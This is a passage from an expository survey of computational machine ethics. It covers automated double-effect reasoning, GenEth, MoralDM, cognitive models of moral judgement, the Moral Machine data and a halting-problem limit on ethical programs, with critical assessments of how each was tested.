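The *doctrine of double effect* allows an act that does both good and harm if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it to bring about the good, and if the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. The fourth step of Arkin's governor draws on a stricter version, in which soldiers must also try to reduce the harm to civilians.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks the clauses one by one. In the table, *a* is the agent, α the act, *t* the time and σ the situation. Γ is all the information the program has about the world, ⊢ means "proves", and ⊬ means "does not prove". **O** stands for "ought" and **I** for "intends". The function μ gives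 the value of a state of affairs, and the sum runs up to a chosen time horizon *H*.

| Clause | In words | In symbols (simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ **O**(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)) |
| 2 | Its net value exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ Σ [μ(states α starts) − μ(states α ends)] > γ |
| 3a | The agent intends some good effect *g* | Γ ⊢ **I**(*a*, *t*, *g*) |
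| 3b | The agent intends no bad effect *b* | Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, *b*) |
| 4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(*b* ▷ *g*) |
| 5 | The agent would rather not have to act | Left for future work |

The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program removes every fact that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still occurs. If it doesn't, the bad effect counts as a means.

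Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied this to two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

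Nothing in the program's facts forbids either act, so both pass clause 1. Each act leaves one person dead instead of two, a gain of 1, so both pass clause 2. For clause 3, the researchers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people. From this the program derives an intention to save them, but it cannot derive an intention to kill the third person, so both acts pass. Only clause 4 separates the cases. If the program removes the person on the side track, the trolley still changes tracks and the two people still live, so his death is a side effect and switching is permissible. If it removes the man the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death counts as a means and the program rejects the push.

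These are the verdicts the doctrine should give, but the program's test removes the man entirely, not just his death. It cannot distinguish a rescue that depends on his death from one that depends only on his body being in the way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and say it becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects.

They also hope to use the clauses to check systems built by others, including neural networks, but this requires knowing what a system intends. They imagine two driverless cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. The cars' moral performance is the same on this occasion, so a test of outputs alone would pass both. The difference in intention matters for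 predicting what the car that likes killing dogs will do when the road is clear and a dog is on the pavement. But the researchers say that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, and asking it to report its intentions would mean relying on its honesty.

The model also has no way to handle uncertainty. In its trolley cases, everyone on the track will certainly die, while a real robot would have only probabilities. Speed may also be a problem. The prover took 0.49 seconds to check clause 4 for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push, but each scene had fewer than 40 formulae. No program can always decide whether a conclusion follows in this kind of logic, so a prover may search for a very long time without finding an answer. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) cites later work in which the same researchers and their colleagues formalised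 virtue ethics and self-sacrifice.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

The governor and the double-effect program start with principles that people have already written down. The program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) instead works out a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. One of its domains is assisted driving, where the question is whether the car should take control from the driver. The program scores each action on five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. A score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

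Suppose a driver is drifting in and out of the lane on an empty road. With the duties in that order, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist says the car should take control. The program subtracts the second list from the first and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), so the right action is two points better on staying in lane and two points worse on autonomy. It stores this difference as a positive example and its reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as a negative one.

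The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other, and gradually raises the minimum score for each duty until the principle rejects all the negative examples. If the principle then also rejects a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must find a morally relevant difference between them, which may be a new duty or a wider scale for an old one. The Andersons use clauses because they had shown earlier that giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture how duties interact.

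After six driving cases, the program's principle was that one action is ethically preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least one point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better on preventing collisions.
- It is at least one point better on preventing imminent harm.
- It is at least one point better on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than one point worse on preventing imminent harm.
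- It is no more than one point worse on any of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm.

The drifting driver falls under the first condition. A driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital falls under the third, because the ethicist judged that taking control would put someone at risk.

To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

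This result is less impressive than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The program had also learned from 60% of the cases in the test. Its principle has to reproduce the verdicts it learned from, so the ethicists' agreement on those cases shows that they agreed with the original verdicts, but is little evidence of how the program handles new cases. About eleven questions were new, too few to estimate how often the program would be right in use. The test does support the Andersons' claim that ethicists agree about many ordinary cases. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to press the patient about treatment, and the Andersons think a machine is less likely to be used for that decision.

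### How rarely anyone tested these systems

Even so, GenEth is one of the better-tested programs of its kind. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. More than half the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. Of the rest, about half compared the machine's output with a standard, such as the law or the verdicts of experts or laypeople, and about half gave a formal proof. The survey lists the governor among the machines with example scenarios, the double-effect program among those with proofs, and GenEth among those tested against experts' verdicts.

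The survey also found that only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to prepare the input by hand, for example by describing the situation in logic or turning it into numbers. Tests of these machines leave out perception and may leave out much of the moral judgement too, since the person who prepares the input decides which facts matter. Few papers included source code, which makes their results hard for others to repeat.

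Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for checking whether a machine was working properly, and no agreement on the correct outputs. But they warn against overstating moral disagreement, because extremely difficult dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and in many domains both experts and laypeople largely agree on how to behave. If they are right, researchers could build useful tests for machines with mundane jobs, and such tests are scarce mostly because too little effort has gone into making them.

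It is hard to say how much has changed since 2020. In *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, Narayanan (2023) still called ethical reasoning for robots a relatively under-explored area, although his review covers approaches ranging from neural networks to fuzzy logic. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) also studied their care robot in simulation.

### Where readable rules help and where they fail

Explicit rules make decisions traceable. A commander can see which constraint blocked a strike, and GenEth can identify the clause that led to a choice and the ethicists' cases that the clause came from. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons say they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. A record of these links would help investigators find out whose rule was at fault.

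Fixed rules also give the same output for the same input, at least if a theorem prover has time to finish. This makes the program more predictable for anyone who has its rules and inputs. Testers can reproduce a failure, correct the rule and check that the correction worked.

But the inputs are often judgements themselves. One GenEth test question was about a driver who is "mildly exceeding the speed limit". Suppose taking control would be two points worse for the driver's autonomy, and the only other duty at stake is keeping to the speed limit. The table applies the five conditions to three ways of scoring this driver. The scores are invented.

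| Speed-limit score if the car leaves the driver alone | Score if it takes control | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Taking control |
| 0 | 1 | Each is preferable to the other |
| 0 | 0 | Leaving the driver alone |

The rules are the same in every row, but the car does opposite things in the first and the last. In the middle row, taking control meets the fourth condition and leaving the driver alone meets the fifth, so the principle doesn't settle which the car should do. Someone has to decide how bad mild speeding is before the program can reason about it, and that decision largely determines what the car does.

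"Combatant" is an input of the same kind, but much harder to determine. A man with a rifle beside a road may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer. The governor's first step reduces this question to a single true-or-false assertion, and the later steps cannot correct an error in it. The governor can still improve on a drone that fires at every enemy it identifies, by blocking some of those attacks. But if the drone mistakes a wedding party for enemy soldiers, the governor will apply the laws of war as if the guests were soldiers.

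Rules can also be wrong because nobody thought of a case. None of the six driving cases sets staying in lane against a person's life. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control would do better at staying in lane, so it meets the first condition regardless of the pedestrian. Leaving the driver alone would do better at preventing imminent harm, so it meets the third. The principle ranks each action above the other and gives no reason to spare the pedestrian. The Andersons say that a principle from so few cases cannot cover everything a car might meet, and that more cases would refine it. An ethicist could fix this gap in minutes, but only after somebody thinks of the case, which is the same difficulty Scheutz finds with built-in precautions.

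A designer can at least choose what happens when a rule or fact is missing. An act passes clause 1 of the double-effect program unless the program can prove that the act is forbidden, so a missing prohibition makes the program more permissive. The governor's prohibitions would work the same way if it treated missing assertions as false, and a cemetery missing from the map would then get no protection. A missing obligation in the governor is safer, because the drone holds its fire unless a rule requires it to attack.

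Explicit rules can also leave a robot with no permitted option, as Scheutz pointed out. Narayanan gives the example of a car that must either hit a cyclist or swerve into a mother and child on the pavement. A program that ranks actions, as GenEth does, can still choose the lesser harm if its principle covers the case. The governor can nearly always avoid the problem by stopping the drone from firing, though this may let a target escape or even lead to soldiers' deaths. A car travelling at speed has no such option, because braking, swerving and carrying on could all hurt someone.

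## Models of how people make moral judgements

The ethical governor, the double-effect program and GenEth all get their principles from specialists. Cognitive scientists instead collect ordinary people's verdicts on moral problems and write programs to reproduce them, preferably by steps like the ones people go through. A roboticist could install such a program as a robot's moral reasoner, or use it to predict how people near a robot will react to what it does. For either use, the program must match people's verdicts, including those on cases that weren't used to build it.

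### Protected values and remembered cases

MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, reproduces human choices that simple cost-benefit reasoning fails to predict. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the psychological literature in which a convoy is bringing food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People tended to leave the convoy on its course. Psychologists explain this by *protected values* (also called sacred values), such as human life, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. When a protected value is at stake, people pay less attention to numbers and prefer doing nothing to an act that violates the value.

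MoralDM works through a scenario in these steps:

1. A language program translates a simplified English version into logic, with some human help.
2. The program adds up the utility of each choice. Redirecting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900.
3. It checks whether the two utilities, *A* and *B*, are close. They count as close if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|), where *k* is between 0 and 1. A protected value raises *k*, so that larger differences count as close.
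4. If no protected value is at stake, it picks the choice with the higher utility. If one is, and the utilities are close, it picks the choice that doesn't violate the value. If they are far apart, it goes back to the higher utility.
5. At the same time, a second module compares the scenario with cases the program has already solved. It looks for a shared causal structure and copies the decision that the most matching cases support. If the two modules disagree, the rules win.

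The printed formulas do not give the result that Dehghani and colleagues report for the convoy. The formulas set *k* to 1 − |*a*|/|*b*|, where *a* and *b* are the two utilities, so *k* is 0 here. The adjustment for a protected value is *k*/(1 − *k*), which is also 0, although the paper's worked example gives it as 1. Even if *k* were 1, the utilities would not count as close, because they differ by 1,800 and the limit is 900. Someone who followed the formulas by hand would therefore expect MoralDM to redirect the convoy. The program presumably runs slightly different rules, in which case people cannot rely on the published ones to predict what it will do.

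For the first test of MoralDM, Dehghani and colleagues picked eight scenarios in which people chose the option with the lower total utility. MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight, which random guessing would do about once in 256 attempts. However, a program that always chose the option with the lower total utility would also have matched all eight.

The second test used twelve scenarios, eight of which the researchers had to translate into logic themselves. MoralDM got eleven right. Its rules gave no answer in four, including one about Israeli settlements, where the program had no rule that made land a protected value for Israelis. Analogy gave the right answer in three of those four, for instance by drawing on a stored case about a nature reserve.

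The researchers also varied how many solved cases the analogy module could consult, from one to seven. With more cases, it answered more often and gave more correct answers, but wrong answers went from 18% of decisions to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant. This matters for a robot because a program can call a person when it finds no answer, but a wrong answer would not trigger that call. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus point out that MoralDM compares each new case with every case in its library. This becomes computationally intractable as the library grows, so they explore storing generalisations instead.

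A neural network can learn from cases without any stated moral rules. Marcello Guarini trained a small one on 59 cases involving two people, Jack and Jill, and tested it on another 267. In each case, one of them kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. The network takes in a case phrase by phrase, keeping a trace of what came before, and its output should be 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if not. Guarini found that it learned much better when he also gave it verdicts on partial cases.

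The network learned to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible and allowing someone to die for the same reason as permissible, and it did so in all 33 test cases of each kind. Guarini then examined the 24 numbers the network uses to represent each case before it produces an output. By his measure of similarity, a killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's output classified it as impermissible. An engineer who inspected only these numbers might therefore predict the wrong output.

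Guarini's explanation is that killing always counts against an act and escaping a burden always counts in its favour, but the weight of each changes between the two stages. He takes this as evidence that the network does not classify each case as an indivisible whole. This reading of the network is plausible, but it provides little evidence of how people make moral judgements. Guarini knows of no research on how people measure the similarity of moral situations, and he chose his own measure partly for its mathematical convenience. The network can also represent only a narrow range of situations, with no input for a motive outside its six or for a third person who wants to help Jill.

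### Deliberation against a clock

MoralDM and Guarini's network both start from a finished description of the situation. LIDA, a model of human cognition as a whole, also includes the stages that produce such a description. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, describes how LIDA makes moral decisions with the same machinery it uses for other decisions.

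LIDA runs five to ten cycles a second. In each cycle, the system combines what it senses with memories to build a model of the current situation. Parts of this model compete for attention, and the system broadcasts the winner to all its modules, which helps it select an action. Positive or negative feelings influence which part wins. Wallach and colleagues think that people make most moral decisions in a single cycle, without deliberating.

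LIDA needs many cycles to handle new or difficult situations. Suppose an employee wants to copy her company's expensive photo-editing software onto her home computer. One process brings the proposal to mind and starts a timer. Another finds the rule "thou shalt not steal" in memory and generates an objection, which stops the timer. A supporting process then adds that she would use the software for work, which restarts the timer. LIDA acts on a proposal if the timer runs out without a further objection. To prevent endless argument, the timer is set slightly shorter at each restart, and each argument weakens when it is repeated. If the same rule prevails often enough, it becomes automatic, and the idea of copying software no longer comes up.

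Under this design, an objection counts only if the system retrieves it before the timer runs out, so the system could do something wrong because it retrieved the relevant rule too slowly. That may well be true of people too. But a care robot with this design might override a patient's refusal when it is busy, even if it would respect the same refusal at a quieter time.

Wallach and colleagues had implemented only parts of LIDA, the successor to IDA, a system that found new postings for US sailors. They had no moral judgements from LIDA to compare with people's. They say that nobody can tell whether a complete LIDA would have enough moral acumen without building and testing it. At that stage, LIDA was useful as a list of what a moral machine might need.

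### Learned aversions and calculated outcomes

Psychologists have much more data on the trolley problem, usually with five workers in danger instead of two people. Most people think flipping the switch is acceptable, but only a small minority would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. One influential explanation is that controlled reasoning inclines people towards saving the five in both cases, while an emotional aversion to close-up harm inclines them against pushing the man.

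Cushman (2013) argues that the contrast between reason and emotion is wrong in its current form. The supposedly rational process must also make people want to save five lives, and the emotional one must process enough information to distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case. He replaces this contrast with one between two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward and punishment.

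A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and corrects it after each experience:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α(*r* − *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the stored value of action *a*, *r* is the reward that followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In Cushman's example, a learner expects a reward of 1.3, receives 2.0 and raises its estimate to 1.5, so α is about 0.29. Fuller versions store separate values for the same action in different situations. They also treat reaching a situation where a valuable action is available as a reward, which lets value spread backwards along a chain of actions. The learner comes to prefer the early steps without any record of where they lead.

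A *model-based* learner has a causal model of the world and works out the value of an action from its possible outcomes:

value of *a* in situation *s* = Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

*P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *s*′, *V*(*s*′) is the value of that outcome, and the sum covers all the outcomes.

An invented example shows how the two can produce different judgements. Suppose a child receives a reward of −1 every time she pushes someone, because the victim cries or an adult scolds her, and α is 0.3. Her value for pushing starts at 0, falls to −0.3, −0.51 and −0.66 over the first three pushes, and reaches −0.97 after the tenth. Flipping switches has had no bad results, so its value stays at 0. Suppose also that each death has a value of −1 and that either act would certainly stop the trolley from killing the five.

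| Case | Model-free value of acting | Model-based value of acting | Model-based value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Footbridge | −0.97 | −1 | −5 |

The model-based learner would flip the switch and push the man. The model-free learner assigns no negative value to flipping the switch but a strongly negative value to pushing the man, which is why only the footbridge case feels like a conflict. The two kinds of value are on different scales, so the table doesn't predict which system determines the judgement.

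Cushman draws on several kinds of evidence for the two systems. One comes from experiments in which researchers trained rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they lost interest in it. Under some conditions, the rats still pressed the lever, as a model-free learner would. Under others, they behaved as though they knew the lever produced food they no longer wanted.

People can also dislike an action that they know will do no harm. Cushman and colleagues had volunteers pretend to attack an experimenter, for example by shooting the experimenter in the face with a heavy replica gun. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. They constricted more than when the volunteers watched someone else do the same or made similar movements that did not resemble an attack.

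In a later set of studies, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how upset they would be by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harms such as seeing a footballer break a leg. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted whether people rejected sacrificing one person in moral dilemmas, even when they completed the two questionnaires two years apart. Aversion to the harms predicted it weakly or not at all.

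The account can also explain why people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. A model-free system mostly stores values for actions, and "doing nothing" is always available, so that option acquires little value of its own. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is harder to explain, because flipping a switch can do either. Cushman suggests that people also learn values for *subgoals*. Someone who uses a man to stop a trolley must adopt the subgoal of harming a person, a subgoal that has usually ended badly. Someone who diverts the trolley onto him needs only the subgoal of diverting a threat. Cushman reports that this distinction accounts for about half the difference between people's judgements of pushing the man and flipping the switch.

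Molly Crockett made a related proposal in *Models of morality*, also in 2013. She added a third, Pavlovian system, which produces inborn reactions such as recoiling from something unpleasant. This system might make people stop thinking through a plan as soon as they imagine a death in it, before they consider the five people the plan would save.

The main weakness of Cushman's account is that it does not specify how people describe an action. Pushing the man off the footbridge can be described as a push, as harm to a person or as a way of saving several lives, and past experience gives each description a different value. A researcher who already knows people's verdict can therefore choose the description that fits it. Cushman makes one prediction that avoids this problem. He predicts that people will find it worse to push someone with their hands than with their buttocks, even with equal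 force and contact, because pushing with the hands is a more typical way to do harm. Researchers had not yet tested this prediction when he wrote.

A robot that uses stored values can act quickly and predictably in the conditions where it learned them, but it can choose badly when the consequences of an action change, as the rats did. A robot that uses a causal model can change its plans at once, but it needs more computation, and its choices are only as good as the model's probabilities. People may combine the two methods by learning when to rely on each. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory of moral decision-making* presents a model that learns how much weight to give moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning, and reports that a large online experiment confirmed the model's predictions. The paper's premise is that human moral decisions are "often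 remarkably robust" because people use both rules and cost-benefit reasoning.

### Inferring intentions and values

A person who watches someone flip a switch can't see what he intended and has to infer it. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) model this inference as Bayesian. The observer starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises these probabilities based on what the person does. In their model, an agent intends an effect if he would have chosen differently had his action not produced it.

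Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. He would have left the switch alone if diverting the trolley couldn't save the five, so he intended to save them. He would still have diverted it if no one had been on the other track, so he didn't intend the one person's death. If he had instead let two strangers die to save his brother, an observer would infer that he cares about his brother far more than about strangers, and could predict his later choices from this.

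The model combines these inferred intentions with the expected outcomes to predict how permissible people will find the act, and it captured the pattern of people's judgements across a set of trolley problems. It therefore offers a way to test for double effect without requiring the agent to report its intentions. However, the researchers drew the causal diagram for each case by hand, and everyone in the story knows exactly what each action will do. An observer of a real robot would also have to infer its beliefs, because a robot that runs over a dog might give no weight to dogs' welfare or might have failed to detect the dog.

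Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Josh Tenenbaum then proposed a theory of how people acquire their moral values. As Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) summarise it in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, people watch and interact with others and infer how much weight those others give to abstract categories such as kin. Those few weights apply to countless cases, which would explain how children can learn a morality from so little evidence. In the theory, learners also move their own values towards those of people they care about. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues demonstrated this mainly with simulated learners, which shows that such learning could work. Testing whether children learn this way would require observing them over time.

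### The Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues applied the idea of abstract weights to the largest collection of moral judgements available, which came from the Moral Machine. This website asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each session had thirteen scenes, and in each the visitor chose which of two groups would die. The scenes used twenty kinds of character, which differed in age, sex, social status, fitness and species, and some pedestrians were crossing against a red light. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

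Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. They also tended to favour people crossing legally and people of higher social status. They showed smaller preferences for sparing fit people, women and pedestrians, and only a slight preference for letting the car stay on its course.

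The countries fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues named Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and several Muslim-majority countries, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries, and its respondents had a weaker preference for people over pets. The respondents were volunteers who found the website, and many were young, male and college-educated, so these differences may not hold for whole populations.

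Kim and colleagues tried to predict the choices of individual respondents. Their model first turns the characters in a scene into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "child". A respondent has a weight *w* for each feature, and the utility of saving a group is the sum of the weights of its features. The probability that the respondent makes the car swerve follows a logistic rule:

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*))

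*U* is the utility of the group that swerving saves minus the utility of the group that staying on course saves. If the two are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 or 0 as the difference grows.

In one scene from the site, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills three passengers, who are two adults and a child. Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 0.5 to each person saved, −0.3 to each who is old, 0.4 to each child and −0.2 to each who crosses illegally. (These weights are invented.)

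- Swerving saves the pedestrians, with a utility of 3 × (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.
- Staying saves the passengers, with a utility of 3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9.
- *U* is therefore −1.9, and the probability of swerving is 1/(1 + *e*^1.9), or about 13%.

If a second respondent has the same weights except that old age counts as +0.3, the pedestrians' utility rises to 1.8. *U* becomes −0.1 and the probability of swerving is about 48%, which is a near tie, whereas the first respondent had a clear preference.

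Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights reliably for one person, so Kim and colleagues use a *hierarchical* model, which assumes that the weights of people in the same group scatter around a group average. The model estimates the average, the individual weights and the correlations between weights together. If people who favour infants usually favour pregnant women, for example, an answer about one is evidence about the other. When a respondent's answers provide little evidence about a feature, the model estimates that person's weight for it to be near the group average.

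Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people sampled from 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the last five. Accuracy rose as the groups grew, and the model did better than versions that left out either the group or the differences between individuals.

In a separate test, 1,727 Americans took longer to respond to scenes for which the model's probability was close to one half. Kim and colleagues had not used the response times to fit the model, so this is good evidence that it captures something about which choices people find hard. It doesn't show that people add up weighted features, since other models could identify the same hard cases.

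The model also allows for principles that a sum of features cannot express. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, argue that ordinary experiments often identify principles that matter to people but do not generalise to situations where those principles conflict. They use a powerful machine-learning model of the Moral Machine data to improve a simpler one that people can still interpret. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) develops this approach by looking for choices that the powerful model predicted but the simple one got wrong, because the simple model's errors on those choices are unlikely to be noise.

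Julian De Freitas and colleagues question the value of these choices in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020). They argue that such situations will be rare on real roads, that a car would have trouble recognising one, and that it might not have enough control to choose between victims. Respondents on the website are told that the brakes have failed, who is a doctor and exactly who will die, none of which a car's software could determine with certainty.

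The site also forced people to choose between the two groups. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, most did so for characteristics such as sex. On the original site, people who thought sex irrelevant still had to pick a side. If they picked at random, a slight preference among the rest would appear to be the preference of the whole sample. This criticism is more damaging than the one about realism, because artificial cases can still reveal how people think, provided the experiment includes the answer most of them would give.

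### Rules people would agree to

In all these models, the judgement of an action depends on its features, its history or its effects. People sometimes object to a harmless action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Sydney Levine and colleagues modelled this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). In one of their stories, someone who fishes in a shared lake wants to use a new hook that catches more fish. One person using it would make no difference, but if many people did, the fish would disappear.

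The experimenters varied how many others would be interested in using the hook. People found it less acceptable for the one person to use it when many others were interested, although his own use did no harm in either version. The model predicts this because it evaluates what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to. A model based only on the actual outcome predicts no difference, and neither does one based on existing rules, since the lake has none. Children's judgements followed a pattern similar to adults'.

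The result is particularly clear because the experimenters changed the one thing that only universalisation takes into account. But the method depends on describing the action correctly and knowing who else wants to do it. If the rule is that everyone may use this hook, the fish die out, but if the rule is that everyone may use it when fewer than three others do, they survive. A robot would have to find a sensible description itself, whereas the stories in the experiment supply one.

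Levine, Nick Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman have since placed universalisation within a broader theory, *resource-rational contractualism*. They propose that moral judgement aims at what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain under ideal conditions. Such bargaining is almost never practical, so people approximate it with methods that take different amounts of effort. Following a rule such as "don't damage other people's property" takes the least. Universalising and imagining how a negotiation would go both take more.

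Levine and colleagues found in experiments that imagined bargaining, or considering what the people affected would agree to, sometimes explains when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. Neither the rule itself nor a count of the benefits explains these judgements. For example, if a neighbour's house is on fire while she is away and the only way to get water to it is through her locked gate, most people would break the gate despite the rule against it, because she would obviously agree.

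In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine and a larger group recommend the same approach for AI systems. It is attractive for robotics because a machine can use predictable rules that take little computation most of the time and save harder reasoning for unusual cases. They would want the machine to recognise a case like that of Scheutz's care robot, whose patient is in agony while the connection to the supervisor is down. This is difficult because the machine must recognise the case before doing the harder reasoning. It will break rules it should follow if it classifies too many cases as unusual, and will behave like a machine with only the rules if it classifies too few that way.

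The theory is also hard to refute as a whole. If people follow a rule, researchers can say the rule was a good enough approximation, and if people break it, researchers can say they were bargaining in their heads. To make the theory testable, researchers have to specify in advance how much effort each method takes and when people will switch between methods.

### What a good fit shows

A model that reproduces the average verdict may still predict individuals' judgements poorly. If 60% of people would allow an act, a model that always predicts "allow" matches the majority but is wrong about the other 40%. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating separate weights for each person, but a robot would have to ask a stranger questions before it could do the same.

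A good fit on familiar cases also does not guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere. For example, two invented models of how people value numbers of lives both give a 62% chance that a person will save two people instead of one. In the first, each life adds 0.5 to the utility of a choice. In the second, utility depends on the logarithm of the number of lives, scaled to match the first model's prediction for two against one. For a choice between saving 60 people and saving 50, the first model gives a 99% chance of saving the larger group, and the second gives 53%. Someone who had tested the models only on two against one could not tell which to trust for the larger groups.

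More data of the same kind might not help, because Kim and colleagues took their held-out scenes from the same website as the scenes they used for fitting. Language models trained on large collections of moral verdicts learn from a far wider range of cases, but their designers face the same question about cases unlike any in the collection.

A model can also fit people's verdicts perfectly when those verdicts are wrong. One that accurately reproduced the Moral Machine data would reproduce a preference for saving people of higher social status, which would not be fair just because most people held it. To use the model as a standard for a robot, designers need a reason to think that people judge such cases well.

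A learned aversion to pushing people can be useful when calculations are unreliable. This is true even if, as Cushman's account suggests, people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because pushing went badly when they were children, a reason that has nothing to do with the five workers and may seem to make their judgement doubtful. Suppose the man will die if someone pushes him, and the trolley will also kill the five unless his body stops it. On the earlier values, pushing is better than doing nothing if the chance of stopping the trolley is above 20%. A robot that puts this chance at 90% when it is really 5% will push him, and probably six people will die instead of five. An aversion to pushing would prevent that mistake, but four more people would die whenever the robot's estimate was right and the push would have worked. Which policy saves more people depends on how often such estimates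 are right, and people's verdicts on trolley problems can't settle that, because the push is certain to work in those problems.

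## What can be proved about a moral machine

A model that has matched people's verdicts on every case so far may still get the next one wrong. Some computer scientists therefore look for proofs, which hold for every case that meets their assumptions, including untested cases. Some of these proofs show limits on what any moral machine could do, and others show that a particular program will follow its rules.

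### A choice no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, construct a trolley problem in which one option is clearly better, the robot has all the information and nothing happens by chance, yet no program can always pick the better option. A notorious villain who says she has repented has designed an automatic control for a railway switch. She delivers it in person, along with its source code. Workers are repairing one of the tracks, and a robot has to decide whether to detain her. If any input signal would make the control send a trolley onto the workers' track, the robot should keep her in custody. Otherwise, it should release her and let her install the control.

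The argument relies on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case:

1. Suppose a program A could always tell whether a program stops on a given input.
2. Someone could then write a program A′ that reads the text of any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when it receives its own text as input. If B stops, A′ goes into an endless loop. If B doesn't stop, A′ stops.
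3. Now give A′ its own text. If it stops, it must go into an endless loop, and if it doesn't stop, it must stop. Both are contradictions, so A cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then show that a robot that always judged the engineer correctly could solve the halting problem. For any program B and any input to it, the engineer can write a control that receives a signal of *n* bits, runs B on that input for *n* steps, and sends the trolley towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. A long enough signal will endanger the workers if and only if B eventually stops, so the robot can't know whether to release the engineer without knowing whether B stops.

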